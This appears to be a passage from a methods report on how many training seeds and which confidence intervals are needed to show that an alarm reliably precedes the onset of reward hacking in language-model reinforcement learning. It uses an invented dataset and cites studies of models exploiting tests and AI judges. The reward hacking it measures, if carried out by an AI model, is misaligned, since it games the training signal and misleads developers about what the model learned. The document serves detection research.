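To rely on an alarm, a developer needs to know how often it comes before onset in runs that hack. Stronger reliability claims need more seeds, and only seeds whose runs hack count toward the number needed. In the second invented set, the alarm came first in seven of the eight hacking runs. That result is just enough for the sign test to reject a reliability of 50%, but eight runs are far too few to show a reliability of 90%.

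### What a perfect record shows

Suppose the alarm comes before onset in all *n* hacking runs. If the true reliability is *r* and the runs are independent, the probability of such a record is *r*ⁿ. We can rule out any *r* that would produce it less than 5% of the time. The smallest value left is a lower bound with 95% confidence:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Hacking runs, all with an early alarm | Lower bound on reliability |
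|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Three perfect runs are therefore compatible with an alarm that fails in more than 60% of hacking runs. After *n* perfect runs, the failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. For ten runs, this approximation gives 30%, and the exact figure is 26%.

A good signal will often fail to produce a perfect record. If its true reliability is 95%, all 29 alarms will be early only 23% of the time. Even at 99%, all 29 will be early only 75% of the time. A late alarm in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the signal is bad.

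A team can plan for this by allowing some failures and training more runs. Each row of the next table gives a test that a signal that is 90% reliable or less would pass at most 5% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Hacking runs needed | Chance that a 95% reliable signal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
| 11 | 179 | 81% |

The last row needs so many runs because reliabilities of 90% and 95% are hard to tell apart. A signal with 99% reliability is much easier to confirm, since it would pass the 46-run test 92% of the time. The team has to choose a row before training, because adding seeds after a failure would make the test easier to pass than the table implies.

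### Intervals for seven early alarms out of eight

When some alarms fail, a team can report an interval for the reliability. On samples this small, the choice of method matters.

| Method | 95% interval for 7 of 8 | 95% interval for 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 47% to nearly 100% | 69% to 100% |
| Wilson | 53% to 98% | 72% to 100% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 55% to 99% | 78% to nearly 100% |
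| Bayesian, uniform prior | 52% to 97% | 72% to nearly 100% |
| Normal approximation | 65% to 110% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 63% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

The *Clopper–Pearson* interval contains every reliability that an exact binomial test would not reject. Its lower limit of 47% is the reliability at which seven or more early alarms out of eight would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true reliability at least 95% of the time, whatever that reliability is, but this guarantee makes it wide. For ten out of ten, the lower limit is 69% instead of the 74% in the first table, because a two-sided interval splits the 5% error equally between its lower and upper limits.

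The *Wilson* interval comes from a normal approximation that uses the spread expected at each candidate reliability, instead of the spread in the sample. For *k* early alarms in *n* runs, it is

center = (*k* + 1.92) ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96 ÷ (*n* + 3.84) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96)

The interval is centered on the success rate after adding about two successes and two failures to the data, so it has some width even when the record is perfect.

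A *Bayesian* interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which reliabilities seem plausible before the experiment. After *k* early alarms out of *n*, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), and the middle 95% of this new distribution is the interval. The uniform prior sets *a* and *b* to 1, and the Jeffreys prior sets both to 0.5. This approach also gives probabilities for particular claims. After seven early alarms out of eight, the uniform prior gives a 98% probability that the reliability exceeds 50%, but only a 23% probability that it exceeds 90%.

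The last two methods fail on small samples. The normal approximation gives an upper limit of 110%, but reliability cannot exceed 100%. After ten successes in ten runs, every bootstrap sample also contains ten successes. The resulting interval of 100% to 100% suggests certainty, although a signal with a reliability of 74% would also succeed in all ten runs one time in twenty.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested all of these methods except the Jeffreys prior on simulated data. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 observations. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals had close to the intended coverage at every size. Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide, and the normal and bootstrap intervals missed the true rate too often. Even with 100 observations, the normal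 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. But their coverage figures are averages over all the true rates, and the Bayesian method had an advantage because its prior matched the distribution that generated those rates. At a particular reliability, the Wilson interval can be too optimistic. If the true reliability is 67%, all eight alarms will be early 4% of the time, and the Wilson lower limit will then be 68%, which is too high. An error in this direction should occur at most 2.5% of the time. A Wilson interval describes a result well, but a team that claims a minimum reliability should use the Clopper–Pearson limit.

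In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) report their results in a way that would also suit alarms. They trained 50 seeds of each method on a small grid, where an agent had to visit certain sites in order before a simulated patient could recover. They plot the share of seeds that triggered recovery in most of their test episodes, with a Wilson interval, and separately report the share of all test episodes with a triggered recovery. One simple method triggered recovery in 42% of the 2,500 episodes, but 50% of its seeds did so in most of their episodes. All 50 seeds of the team's own method met that standard, but the Wilson lower limit was still only 93%.

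### Showing that the alarm usually leads

It takes fewer runs to show that an alarm leads more often than not. The power of the sign test depends on the number of runs and on the true reliability:

| Hacking runs | Early alarms needed for one-sided p < 0.05 | Power at 90% reliability | Power at 70% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 6 | 6 | 53% | 12% |
| 8 | 7 | 81% | 26% |
| 10 | 9 | 74% | 15% |
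| 12 | 10 | 89% | 25% |

An extra run can reduce the power, because the number of early alarms has to be a whole number. With five runs, five early alarms give a p of 0.031. With six runs, five early alarms give a p of 0.11, so the team needs all six to be early, which is less likely than five out of five. A team that can do ten runs should consider an eleventh, which raises the power at 90% reliability from 74% to 91%.

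A weaker signal needs many more runs. If a signal leads in 70% of hacking runs, a study needs about 37 hacking runs for 80% power. Most studies with three to ten seeds would miss such a signal.

The 50% baseline may also be too low, since an alarm unrelated to its run would have been early 66% of the time in the second invented set. If we use 66% as a fixed baseline instead, 11 of 12 alarms have to be early, and the power to detect an alarm with 90% reliability falls from 89% to 66%. With 20 runs, 17 early alarms are enough, and the power is 87%.

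### Detecting an average lead

For a claim about the mean lead time, the number of runs depends on the standard deviation *s* between runs and on the smallest mean lead *d* that the team wants to detect. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs an observed mean at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get past that point 80% of the time, the true mean has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × *s*/√*n*, gives

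*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* ÷ *d*)²

In the second invented set, *s* is 40 steps. Detecting a mean lead of 40 steps then takes about 8 hacking runs, a lead of 20 steps takes 32, and a lead of 10 steps takes 126. The formula assumes that the team knows *s* exactly. A t-test estimates *s* from the same runs, so it needs about two more in each case, or 10, 34 and 128.

These numbers apply only to the average lead time. If lead times follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 steps and a standard deviation of 40 steps, about 16% of the alarms will be late. Ten runs would usually be enough to establish the mean lead of such a signal, but it would warn in time in only about 84% of runs.

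### Why a small pilot gives the wrong number

A team usually estimates *s* from a few pilot runs, and the formula squares *s*, which magnifies any error in the estimate. With eight runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation in the invented set is about 27 to 82 steps, so the team might need as few as 14 runs or as many as 131 to detect a 20-step lead. Removing run 8 alone, with its 120-step lead, would lower *s* to 25 steps and the required number of runs from 32 to 13.

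Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, did a similar calculation for two versions of a learning algorithm on the simulated HalfCheetah robot. With five seeds each, the mean scores were 3,523 and 4,905, but the t-test gave a p of 0.1. From the spread of these runs, they calculated that a test with five seeds per version would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and one with ten seeds 19% of the time. With ten seeds, they found a significant difference.

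Those error rates are for a one-sided test. A two-sided test with ten seeds would miss the difference about 30% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the true difference equals the one observed in the pilot. A team planning a study of a precursor should instead base the calculation on the shortest lead that would be useful.

Colas and colleagues also simulated what happens when the pilot underestimates the standard deviation. To detect a difference of 0.9 standard deviations with 80% power, a team needs 17 seeds per group. If its estimate of the standard deviation is 40% too low, it will plan for only seven, and the real power will be slightly below 50%. About one in six estimates from five runs will be at least 40% too low.

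Real training runs can mislead a team in the same way. In two of the eight environments in *CRAX*, the interval for the mean score was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. A team that had used those three as a pilot would have planned a study with far too few seeds.

Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more seeds than the formula gives. This is good advice for simulations that need little compute, but for a language model the pilot could use more compute than the study. Even with 20 pilot runs, a calculated requirement of 32 runs would have a range of about 18 to 67. Planning with a pessimistic standard deviation is a precaution that needs less compute. In the invented set, the true standard deviation is below 54 steps with 80% confidence, and planning with 54 gives 58 runs.

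They also found that bootstrap tests can produce too many false positives when there are few runs. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them, so any positive result was false. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They advise against using it for such comparisons with fewer than 20 runs.

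### Comparing two recipes or two signals

When a team compares two recipes, both means are uncertain, so each recipe needs twice as many runs as the formula for a single mean gives:

runs per recipe = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*s*² ÷ *d*²

Verma (2026) applies this formula to accuracy scores in the guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per recipe, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. According to one table caption in the guide, a 5-point gain is defensible with three seeds, but this contradicts both the table and the formula. Three seeds per recipe would detect such a gain only about 16% of the time.

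Verma warns that *s* must be the spread between separately trained runs. Using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions, would give a meaningless seed count.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* includes a similar calculation for 90% power. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting 3.2 points takes about 40. But the 4.4 estimate came from only three runs, and its 95% interval is so wide that detecting the 6.3-point difference could take anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds.

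Reducing the spread between seeds can take less compute than training more of them. Verma reports that a setup storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format had about a third of the standard deviation of the usual 16-bit setup, which reduced the number of seeds needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7. This comparison is uncertain if it used few runs. With five runs per setup, a threefold difference in standard deviation would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

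Two precursors are easier to compare than two recipes, because a team can measure both on the same runs. The onset is then the same for both, so it cancels out:

lead of A − lead of B = alarm of B − alarm of A

*s* is now the standard deviation of the gap between the two alarms. If both signals tend to rise early in the same runs, *s* can be much smaller than the standard deviation of either lead time.

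A team can compare the reliability of two alarms on the same runs with the exact *McNemar test*. The test excludes runs where both alarms were early or both failed, and applies a sign test to the rest. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with language models, uses this test on pairs of runs that share a seed, with up to 32 seeds in a comparison.

The McNemar test needs many runs because most runs do not distinguish the signals. If two signals have reliabilities of 90% and 70% and fail independently, they will disagree in about a third of hacking runs. A two-sided test needs at least six disagreements to reach p < 0.05, and about 64 hacking runs for 80% power. A study with ten seeds therefore has little chance of showing which of two fairly good signals is more reliable.

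### What the runs would cost

At about 49 A100 GPU-hours per run, the average for the 4-billion-parameter model that Deng and colleagues trained, the main claims would cost:

| Claim | Hacking runs | A100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Leads more often than not, if the reliability is 90% (81% power) | 8 | 390 |
| Leads on average, if the mean lead is 40 steps (80% power) | 10 | 490 |
| Leads more often than not, if the reliability is 90% (89% power) | 12 | 590 |
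| Reliability of at least 90%, no failures allowed | 29 | 1,420 |
| Leads on average, if the mean lead is 20 steps (80% power) | 34 | 1,670 |
| Reliability of at least 95%, no failures allowed | 59 | 2,890 |
| Reliability of at least 90%, if it is really 95% (81% power) | 179 | 8,770 |

The last claim would take nearly as much compute as all 325 runs in Deng and colleagues' dataset. The real totals are higher, because some runs never hack. If 80% of runs hack, as in the invented set, a team has to train about 36 runs to get 29 that hack, which takes nearly 1,800 GPU-hours. If only 60% do, as on the easier puzzles that Wong and colleagues used, the team needs about 48 runs and nearly 2,400 GPU-hours.

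A team that only wants to estimate reliability can save money by stopping each run once it has confirmed onset, because by then the alarm has either come in time or failed. In the second invented set, this would shorten the average run from 400 steps to 233 and cut the cost by about 40%. However, the team would not learn how late the late alarms were, so it could not calculate a mean lead time.

Some experiments use little enough compute that running enough seeds for a strong reliability claim is practical. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied models that learn to exploit an AI judge. Its runs took an average of 4.8 hours on one GPU, while runs in which an exploit took over needed 2.7 hours because the answers became shorter. The main experiment used three seeds and about 175 GPU-hours. The same compute would cover about 36 average runs of a single recipe, enough to test a warning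 signal for 90% reliability if at least 29 of them hacked.

The least compute-intensive example is *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which trained ten seeds in each of two toy environments, using 12 to 14 GPU-hours per environment. Twenty-nine seeds would take about 35 to 41 GPU-hours per environment. But these agents move around a small grid and write no text, so they cannot be used to test a precursor that depends on a model's answers or reasoning.

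One compromise is to run more seeds on a smaller language model. Deng and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter runs took about 13 GPU-hours each, so 29 of them use about as much compute as eight runs of the larger model. If every alarm were early, the 29 small runs would support a reliability estimate of at least 90%, compared with at least 69% for the eight large runs, but the 90% would apply only to the small model.

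We do not know how well a precursor's reliability carries over between model sizes. Deng and colleagues' simulator used small-model runs to predict onset in a larger model, but it also needed 1,024 answers per puzzle from the larger model before training. It predicts only onset, not alarms. Deng and colleagues also found that a model with a higher initial hack rate could take longer to reach onset, so simple comparisons between models can be misleading. Beigi and colleagues' precursor requires a model to explain how a program gets past the tests, and a small model might learn to hack without being able to explain it.

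Small runs are still useful for finding errors in the measurement code, estimating how much lead times vary, and rejecting signals that should not depend on model size. The team needs runs of the larger model to make claims about it. Five runs would probably expose a signal that had stopped working, since a signal that is 50% reliable would lead in all five only 3% of the time. But they could easily miss a smaller decline, because a signal that is 80% reliable would lead in all five about a third of the time.

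## Interval estimates for the lead time

Reliability measures only whether each alarm was early, but a developer who needs time to respond also wants to know how early the alarm will be. The eight known leads in the second invented set, from smallest to largest, are −10, 10, 10, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 120 steps. A team can use these to estimate the average lead or to predict the lead of the next run, and each task needs its own interval. Both intervals apply only to runs that hack within 400 steps, because the two clean runs have no lead.

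### How one very early alarm moves the t interval

The mean lead is 38.75 steps and the standard deviation is 40.2, so the standard error is 40.2/√8, or 14.2 steps. With eight runs, the multiplier from the t distribution is 2.36, which gives a 95% interval for the mean from 5 to 72 steps.

Some papers use a multiplier of 1.96 whatever the number of runs, as *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) does in its formula. This multiplier would be right if the team knew the true standard deviation. Here it would narrow the interval to between 11 and 67 steps. If lead times follow a bell curve, an interval calculated with 1.96 contains the true mean only about 91% of the time with eight runs, 88% with five and 81% with three.

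Run 8, with its lead of 120 steps, has a large effect on some of the estimates:

| Estimate | All eight runs | Without run 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 39 | 27 |
| Standard deviation | 40 | 25 |
| t interval for the mean | 5 to 72 | 4 to 50 |
| Median | 35 | 30 |
| Order-statistic interval for the median | 10 to 60 (93% confidence) | 10 to 50 (88% confidence) |

Removing run 8 lowers the upper limit of the t interval by 22 steps but the lower limit by only one, because the mean and the standard deviation both fall. This is a useful check, but it does not justify excluding the run.

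A longer lead in one run can also make the t interval include zero. If run 8 had started hacking at step 400 instead of step 320, its alarm would have come 200 steps early. The mean lead would have risen to 49 steps, but the interval would have been −6 to 103. The t interval is symmetric about the mean, so one very early alarm pushes both ends outward.

The lower limit of a t interval is conservative when a few leads are unusually long. In the simulations in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2015), when t intervals for data with a long right tail missed the true mean, they mostly fell below it. A long left tail has the opposite effect. If an alarm is occasionally hundreds of steps late, the lower limit will be too high too often, and a signal may seem to lead on average when it doesn't.

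The t interval needs more runs when the lead times are more skewed. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) cites a rule that a 95% t interval has at least 94% coverage once the number of runs reaches (5.66 × skewness)². The eight leads have a skewness of about 0.9, so the rule gives 26 runs. But eight runs give a poor estimate of skewness, especially if the recipe has rare failures that didn't occur in any of the eight.

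### An interval for the median

The *order-statistic interval* takes two of the sorted leads as its limits. Each run has a 50% chance of a lead below the true median, so the number of leads below it is distributed like the number of heads in eight coin tosses. The interval from the second-smallest lead to the second-largest, here 10 to 60 steps, misses the median only if fewer than two leads fall on one side of it. This has probability 2 × 9/256, or 7%, so the confidence level is 93%. That level does not depend on the shape of the distribution, and ties can only raise it.

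Because the number of runs is a whole number, only certain confidence levels are possible, and exactly 95% is not one of them. The next interval wider than the 93% one extends from −10 to 120 steps and has 99.2% confidence. If run 8 had led by 200 steps, the median and the 93% interval would not have changed.

Even the full range needs at least six runs to contain the median 95% of the time. It contains the median 75% of the time with three runs, 87.5% with four and 94% with five.

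The median is a good choice for claims about a typical run, but it can hide late alarms. A signal could be hundreds of steps late in 40% of runs and still have a positive median lead.

### Four ways to bootstrap eight runs

A bootstrap estimates how much the mean would vary over repeated experiments by using the observed runs as a stand-in for all possible runs. The computer makes one *resample* by drawing eight leads from the eight observed ones, putting each back before the next draw. One resample might be 10, 10, 60, −10, 40, 40, 50 and 30, with a mean of 28.75 steps. It contains the lead of 40 twice and leaves out run 8, as about a third of resamples do. The computer repeats this thousands of times and records each mean. The four common methods turn these resamples into an interval in different ways.

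The *percentile bootstrap* sorts the resampled means and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. For the eight leads, this gives 15 to 66 steps.

The *basic bootstrap* estimates the error of the sample mean instead. The percentile limits are about 24 steps below the sample mean and 27 steps above it. If the sample mean differs from the true mean in the same way, it is between 24 steps too low and 27 steps too high, which puts the true mean between 11 and 62.5 steps. This interval is the mirror image of the percentile interval around the sample mean. Hesterberg advises against using it in practice because, for skewed data, it extends farther on the wrong side of the sample mean.

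*BCa*, short for "bias-corrected and accelerated", keeps the resampled means but chooses different percentiles. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) describes it as a method for biased and skewed bootstrap distributions. It has three steps:

1. Find the share of resampled means below the sample mean, counting ties as half. Here it is 52.2%. The point on a standard bell curve with 52.2% of the area below it is the bias constant, *z*₀ = 0.056.
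2. Calculate the acceleration constant *a* from how much the mean changes when each run is left out in turn. For a mean, this is the sum of the cubed deviations divided by six times the 1.5th power of the sum of the squared deviations. Here it is 0.053.
3. Replace the usual percentiles with

new percentile = Φ(*z*₀ + (*z*₀ + *z*) ÷ (1 − *a*(*z*₀ + *z*)))

Here Φ gives the area under the bell curve to the left of a point, and *z* is −1.96 for the lower limit and 1.96 for the upper. The new percentiles are the 4.7th and 99.0th, which give an interval of 17.5 to 72.5 steps.

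The *studentized bootstrap*, or bootstrap t, replaces the printed t table with one made from the data. For each resample, the computer calculates

*t*\* = (resampled mean − sample mean) ÷ standard error of the resample

In this example, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of *t*\* are −3.24 and 1.85, compared with −2.36 and 2.36 in the usual table. The percentile of −3.24 is so far from zero because resamples without run 8 have both a low mean and a small standard error. The upper percentile sets the lower limit of the interval, and the lower percentile sets the upper limit:

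38.75 − 1.85 × 14.2 = 12.5 and 38.75 + 3.24 × 14.2 = 85

| Method | 95% interval for the mean lead |
|---|---|
| t interval | 5 to 72 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 15 to 66 |
| Basic bootstrap | 11 to 62.5 |
| BCa bootstrap | 17.5 to 72.5 |
| Studentized bootstrap | 12.5 to 85 |

All four bootstrap intervals have lower limits above that of the t interval, so they make the signal look better. A team that tried every method and reported the most favorable result would choose BCa, which is a poor method at this sample size. In Owen's study of samples of 2 to 20 observations, the coverage of BCa intervals was often far below the intended level. The studentized bootstrap came much closer, but its intervals were long and varied widely in length.

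DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, describe both methods as ways to improve on the accuracy of standard intervals by an order of magnitude. That improvement holds in theory as the sample grows, but it isn't guaranteed for eight runs. According to *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018), bootstrap intervals perform worse than classic ones when samples are small.

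The percentile interval is too narrow for two reasons. The resamples vary around the sample mean, which makes the bootstrap standard error too small by a factor of √((*n* − 1)/*n*). The method also ignores uncertainty about the standard deviation, which the t multiplier accounts for. Hesterberg calculates that, with both effects combined, a nominal 95% interval for bell-shaped data covers the mean about 85% of the time with five runs, 90% with ten and 93% with twenty.

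Hesterberg's remedy is to move the percentiles outward until the interval would be as wide as a t interval on bell-shaped data. With eight runs, the endpoints move to the 0.57th and 99.43rd percentiles, and the interval for the invented leads becomes 10 to 75 steps. In Hesterberg's simulations with a strongly skewed distribution, this expanded interval became more accurate than the t interval at seven observations, while the ordinary percentile interval did so only at 35.

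The advice in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that bootstrap intervals are often more robust is therefore misleading for a study with five seeds. It is more reasonable for experiments like those in *When Do Options Help?* (2026), which used 350 seeds per condition in its main simulations and 100,000 resamples. But one of those analyses kept only the averages of ten blocks of 35 seeds, so its bootstrap resampled ten numbers. By Hesterberg's calculation, a bootstrap interval from ten numbers is about 18% too narrow.

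### Why the bootstrap fails with three runs

With three runs, the nominal 95% percentile bootstrap interval for the mean lead time runs from the smallest observed lead to the largest. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely ordered resamples. The lowest possible mean comes from drawing the smallest lead three times, which has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the 2.5th percentile of the resampled means is the smallest lead. By the same argument, the 97.5th percentile is the largest lead.

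If lead times are symmetric around their mean, each run is equally likely to fall above or below it. The range of three runs misses the mean only when all three fall on the same side, which has probability 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so the range's real coverage is 75%.

The first three invented runs have leads of 40, 30 and 10 steps. The t interval for the mean lead is −11 to 65, which includes zero, so it does not establish a positive mean lead. The percentile interval of 10 to 40 seems to, but with three runs it excludes zero whenever all three alarms are early. If leads were distributed symmetrically around a true mean of zero, all three alarms would be early one time in eight, and all three would be late just as often.

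Drawing more bootstrap resamples adds no information about other seeds. If we ignore the order of the draws, *n* different lead times have C(2*n* − 1, *n*) distinct resamples, which is 10 for three runs, 126 for five and 92,378 for ten. Drawing 10,000 resamples of three runs therefore only repeats the same ten combinations. With more runs, additional resamples reduce the random error of the bootstrap itself, and Hesterberg recommends at least 10,000 for routine use.

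BCa doesn't solve the problem, because its limits are also percentiles of the resampled means and cannot lie outside the range of the data. The studentized bootstrap instead makes the interval too wide. In 3 of the 27 resamples, all three leads are the same, so the standard error is zero and *t*\* is infinite. This happens often enough to make both limits infinite. Owen gives the probability of an all-equal resample as *n*^(1 − *n*) if the observations all differ, which falls from 11% with three runs to 0.16% with five.

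Owen proposes a version of the studentized bootstrap whose interval limits are always finite. It gives every run a random positive weight, whereas the ordinary bootstrap draws some runs several times and leaves others out. In a range of small-sample tests, its intervals were shorter than those of the ordinary studentized bootstrap and had better coverage than BCa intervals. It still cannot account for a kind of run that is missing from the data.

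*How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of training methods for language-model agents, compared two methods in three environments using a bootstrap over three seeds. It resampled the seeds first and then the test items within each seed. All three intervals excluded zero. But in every environment, the new method had done better under all three seeds, so only the resampling of test items could have produced a negative difference.

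The paper states that its intervals have approximate coverage and presents the consistent direction of all nine comparisons as its strongest evidence. That consistency is a better argument than the intervals, because if the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, all nine would favor the new method only about one time in 500.

### Tests of two recipes with few seeds

To find out whether a signal gives more warning under one recipe than under another, a team needs a test that compares two groups. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) evaluates several such tests on simulated bell-shaped, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and on samples drawn from 192 real runs of each of two algorithms on the HalfCheetah robot. It measures false positives by giving both groups the same true center, and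 power by shifting one group by a known amount.

The *Welch test* is a t-test that allows the groups to have different spreads. The *Mann–Whitney test* uses only the ranks of the results, and a permutation test shuffles the group labels. The next table shows how often each test detected a true difference of one standard deviation between two groups with bell-shaped distributions.

| Runs per group | t-test | Welch | Mann–Whitney | Permutation | Bootstrap |
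|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 12% | 0% | 25% | 41% |
| 5 | 28% | 27% | 21% | 30% | 46% |
| 10 | 56% | 55% | 51% | 56% | 65% |
| 20 | 87% | 86% | 86% | 87% | 89% |

The bootstrap rejects the null hypothesis too easily, which makes it seem like the most powerful test. For a difference of half a standard deviation, its detection rate fell from 30% with two runs per group to 21% with five. More data should not make a real difference harder to find, so many of the detections with two runs must have been due to chance. Colas and colleagues found that its false-positive rate was far too high unless each group had more than about 40 runs. They advise against using it with fewer than 50, up from 20 in their 2018 paper.

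They also advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, which seems to contradict the use of re-pairing tests on eight runs. The problem is probably how their test handled ties. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and swapping the two groups gives a difference of the same size, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. A correctly counted test can therefore never reach 0.05, but theirs detected a difference in 25% of experiments with three runs per group. A test that counts the real arrangement and all its ties avoids this problem, although it may have little power.

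The rank tests produced many false positives when comparing a skewed distribution with a symmetric one, and more runs made the problem worse. Even with two-peaked distributions of the same shape, a twofold difference in spread raised the false-positive rate above 10%. Lead times could easily produce similar false positives if one recipe has occasional very long leads and the other doesn't.

Colas and colleagues recommend the Welch test, which had the fewest false positives overall. Its false-positive rate could still reach about 10% with skewed data, so they suggest requiring p < 0.01 when the distribution is in doubt. For the two real algorithms, whose means differed by 0.93 standard deviations, tests of the mean needed 10 to 15 runs per algorithm for 80% power.

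### When rare failures are missing from the sample

Patterson and colleagues instead recommend the percentile bootstrap as a default and t intervals when the distribution looks close to a bell curve. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because most of their examples use 30 or 50 runs, and the percentile interval is only slightly too narrow with samples that large.

For their learning algorithm with rare failures, they report that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate estimate of the average. The first number seems optimistic. With a 5% failure rate, 20 runs will include no failures about 36% of the time, and bootstrap resamples of those runs won't include any either. With 30 runs, this still happens about 21% of the time.

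In the sample of ten runs where four intervals missed the true mean, one other interval contained it. That interval used a *Bernstein bound*, which relies on known limits for the data and makes few assumptions about the shape of their distribution. But it covered most of the possible values of the mean. When Patterson and colleagues compared this algorithm with another, they needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference with the Bernstein bound, but only 30 with the percentile bootstrap.

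There is a mathematical reason for this tradeoff. As Owen explains, no useful interval can guarantee its coverage of a mean for every possible distribution, because an extremely rare value could always move the mean without appearing in the sample. Lead times do have limits when training has a fixed length. In the invented set, both the alarm and the onset lie between steps 10 and 400, so no lead can be below −390 or above 390. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a simpler relative of the Bernstein bound, then gives a guaranteed 95% interval for the mean:

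half-width = 780 × √(ln(40) ÷ (2 × 8)) = 375 steps

The interval would run from −336 to 413 steps, which excludes almost nothing.

Another way to handle extreme runs is to use the *interquartile mean*, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the data and averages the rest. For the eight leads, it is 32.5 steps. Patterson and colleagues warn that it can hide rare disasters. Here it would drop the only late alarm along with the lead of 120 steps.

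### From the average to the next run

These intervals all estimate the mean lead time, so they don't show the range in which single runs will fall. Four of the eight observed leads lie outside the percentile interval of 15 to 66 steps.

That takes a prediction interval. If lead times follow a bell curve, it is

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

The 1 under the square root accounts for the spread of single runs, and the 1/*n* for the uncertainty of the mean. For the eight leads, the interval is 38.75 ± 2.36 × 40.2 × 1.06, or −62 to 139 steps. A team that expects at least 20 steps of warning on average may still get an alarm 62 steps late.

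This interval depends much more on the assumption that lead times follow a bell curve than the interval for the mean does, because averaging makes the distribution of a mean more bell-shaped and a single run involves no averaging. The latest alarm in the data was only 10 steps late, and much of the distance down to −62 comes from run 8, whose alarm was unusually early. Without run 8, the interval would be −38 to 92. Even so, the team cannot dismiss a lead of −62, because eight runs give little information about the worst cases.

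Using ranks avoids assuming a bell curve. Before any training, the next run is as likely as each of the other eight to have the smallest lead of the nine. The probability that its lead will exceed the smallest of the first eight is therefore 8/9, or 89%. For *n* earlier runs, it is *n*/(*n* + 1). In the invented set, the smallest lead is −10 steps, so the prediction is that the next alarm will be less than 10 steps late. The same reasoning gives 7/9, or 78%, for a lead of at least 10 steps. Reaching 95% for a lead above the smallest so far requires 19 earlier runs.

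The 89% is an average over repeated experiments, each with eight runs and one more to predict. Some sets of eight include a very late alarm, so nearly every future lead will exceed the smallest lead in the set. When a set includes no late alarms, a smaller share of future leads will exceed its smallest one. A team that will use the same threshold on many future runs needs to allow for the possibility that its own eight runs included no late alarms.

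A tolerance interval states both a share of runs and a confidence level. The formula for a perfect record of early alarms also applies to lead times. Eight runs give 95% confidence that at least 0.05^(1/8), or 69%, of future leads will exceed the smallest observed one. Raising that share to 90% again requires 29 runs.

A two-sided tolerance interval needs more runs. The range of the eight leads, −10 to 120 steps, contains at least 90% of future leads with only 19% confidence. Raising the confidence to 95% would take 46 runs. If the team assumes the leads follow a bell curve, it can reach that confidence with eight runs, but the interval extends 3.14 standard deviations on each side of the mean, from −87 to 165 steps.

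Corazza and colleagues report both kinds of interval, using a percentile bootstrap for average performance and a Wilson interval for the success of a new seed.

### Which interval to report

The best choice depends on both the number of hacking runs and the claim.

| Hacking runs | Average lead | Typical lead | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | t interval | Median and full range, with 75% to 94% confidence | 75% to 83% chance of exceeding the smallest lead |
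| 6 to 10 | t interval, with a studentized bootstrap as a check | Order-statistic interval | 86% to 91% chance of exceeding the smallest lead |
| 20 or more | Studentized bootstrap, with a t interval as a check | Order-statistic interval | At least 95% chance of exceeding the smallest lead; one-sided tolerance bound from 29 runs |

With three to five runs, the team should report every lead time, since they all fit on one line. A t interval assumes that lead times are normally distributed, which cannot be checked with so few runs, but its width accounts for the uncertainty in estimating their spread. A bootstrap interval would be narrower and make the evidence look stronger than it is.

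With six to ten runs, a large gap between the t interval and the studentized bootstrap interval is a sign of skewed data. In the invented set, their upper limits differ by 13 steps, but both lower limits are above zero, so both methods support a positive mean lead, though its size remains very uncertain. Between 10 and 20 runs, the t interval is still the safer main result.

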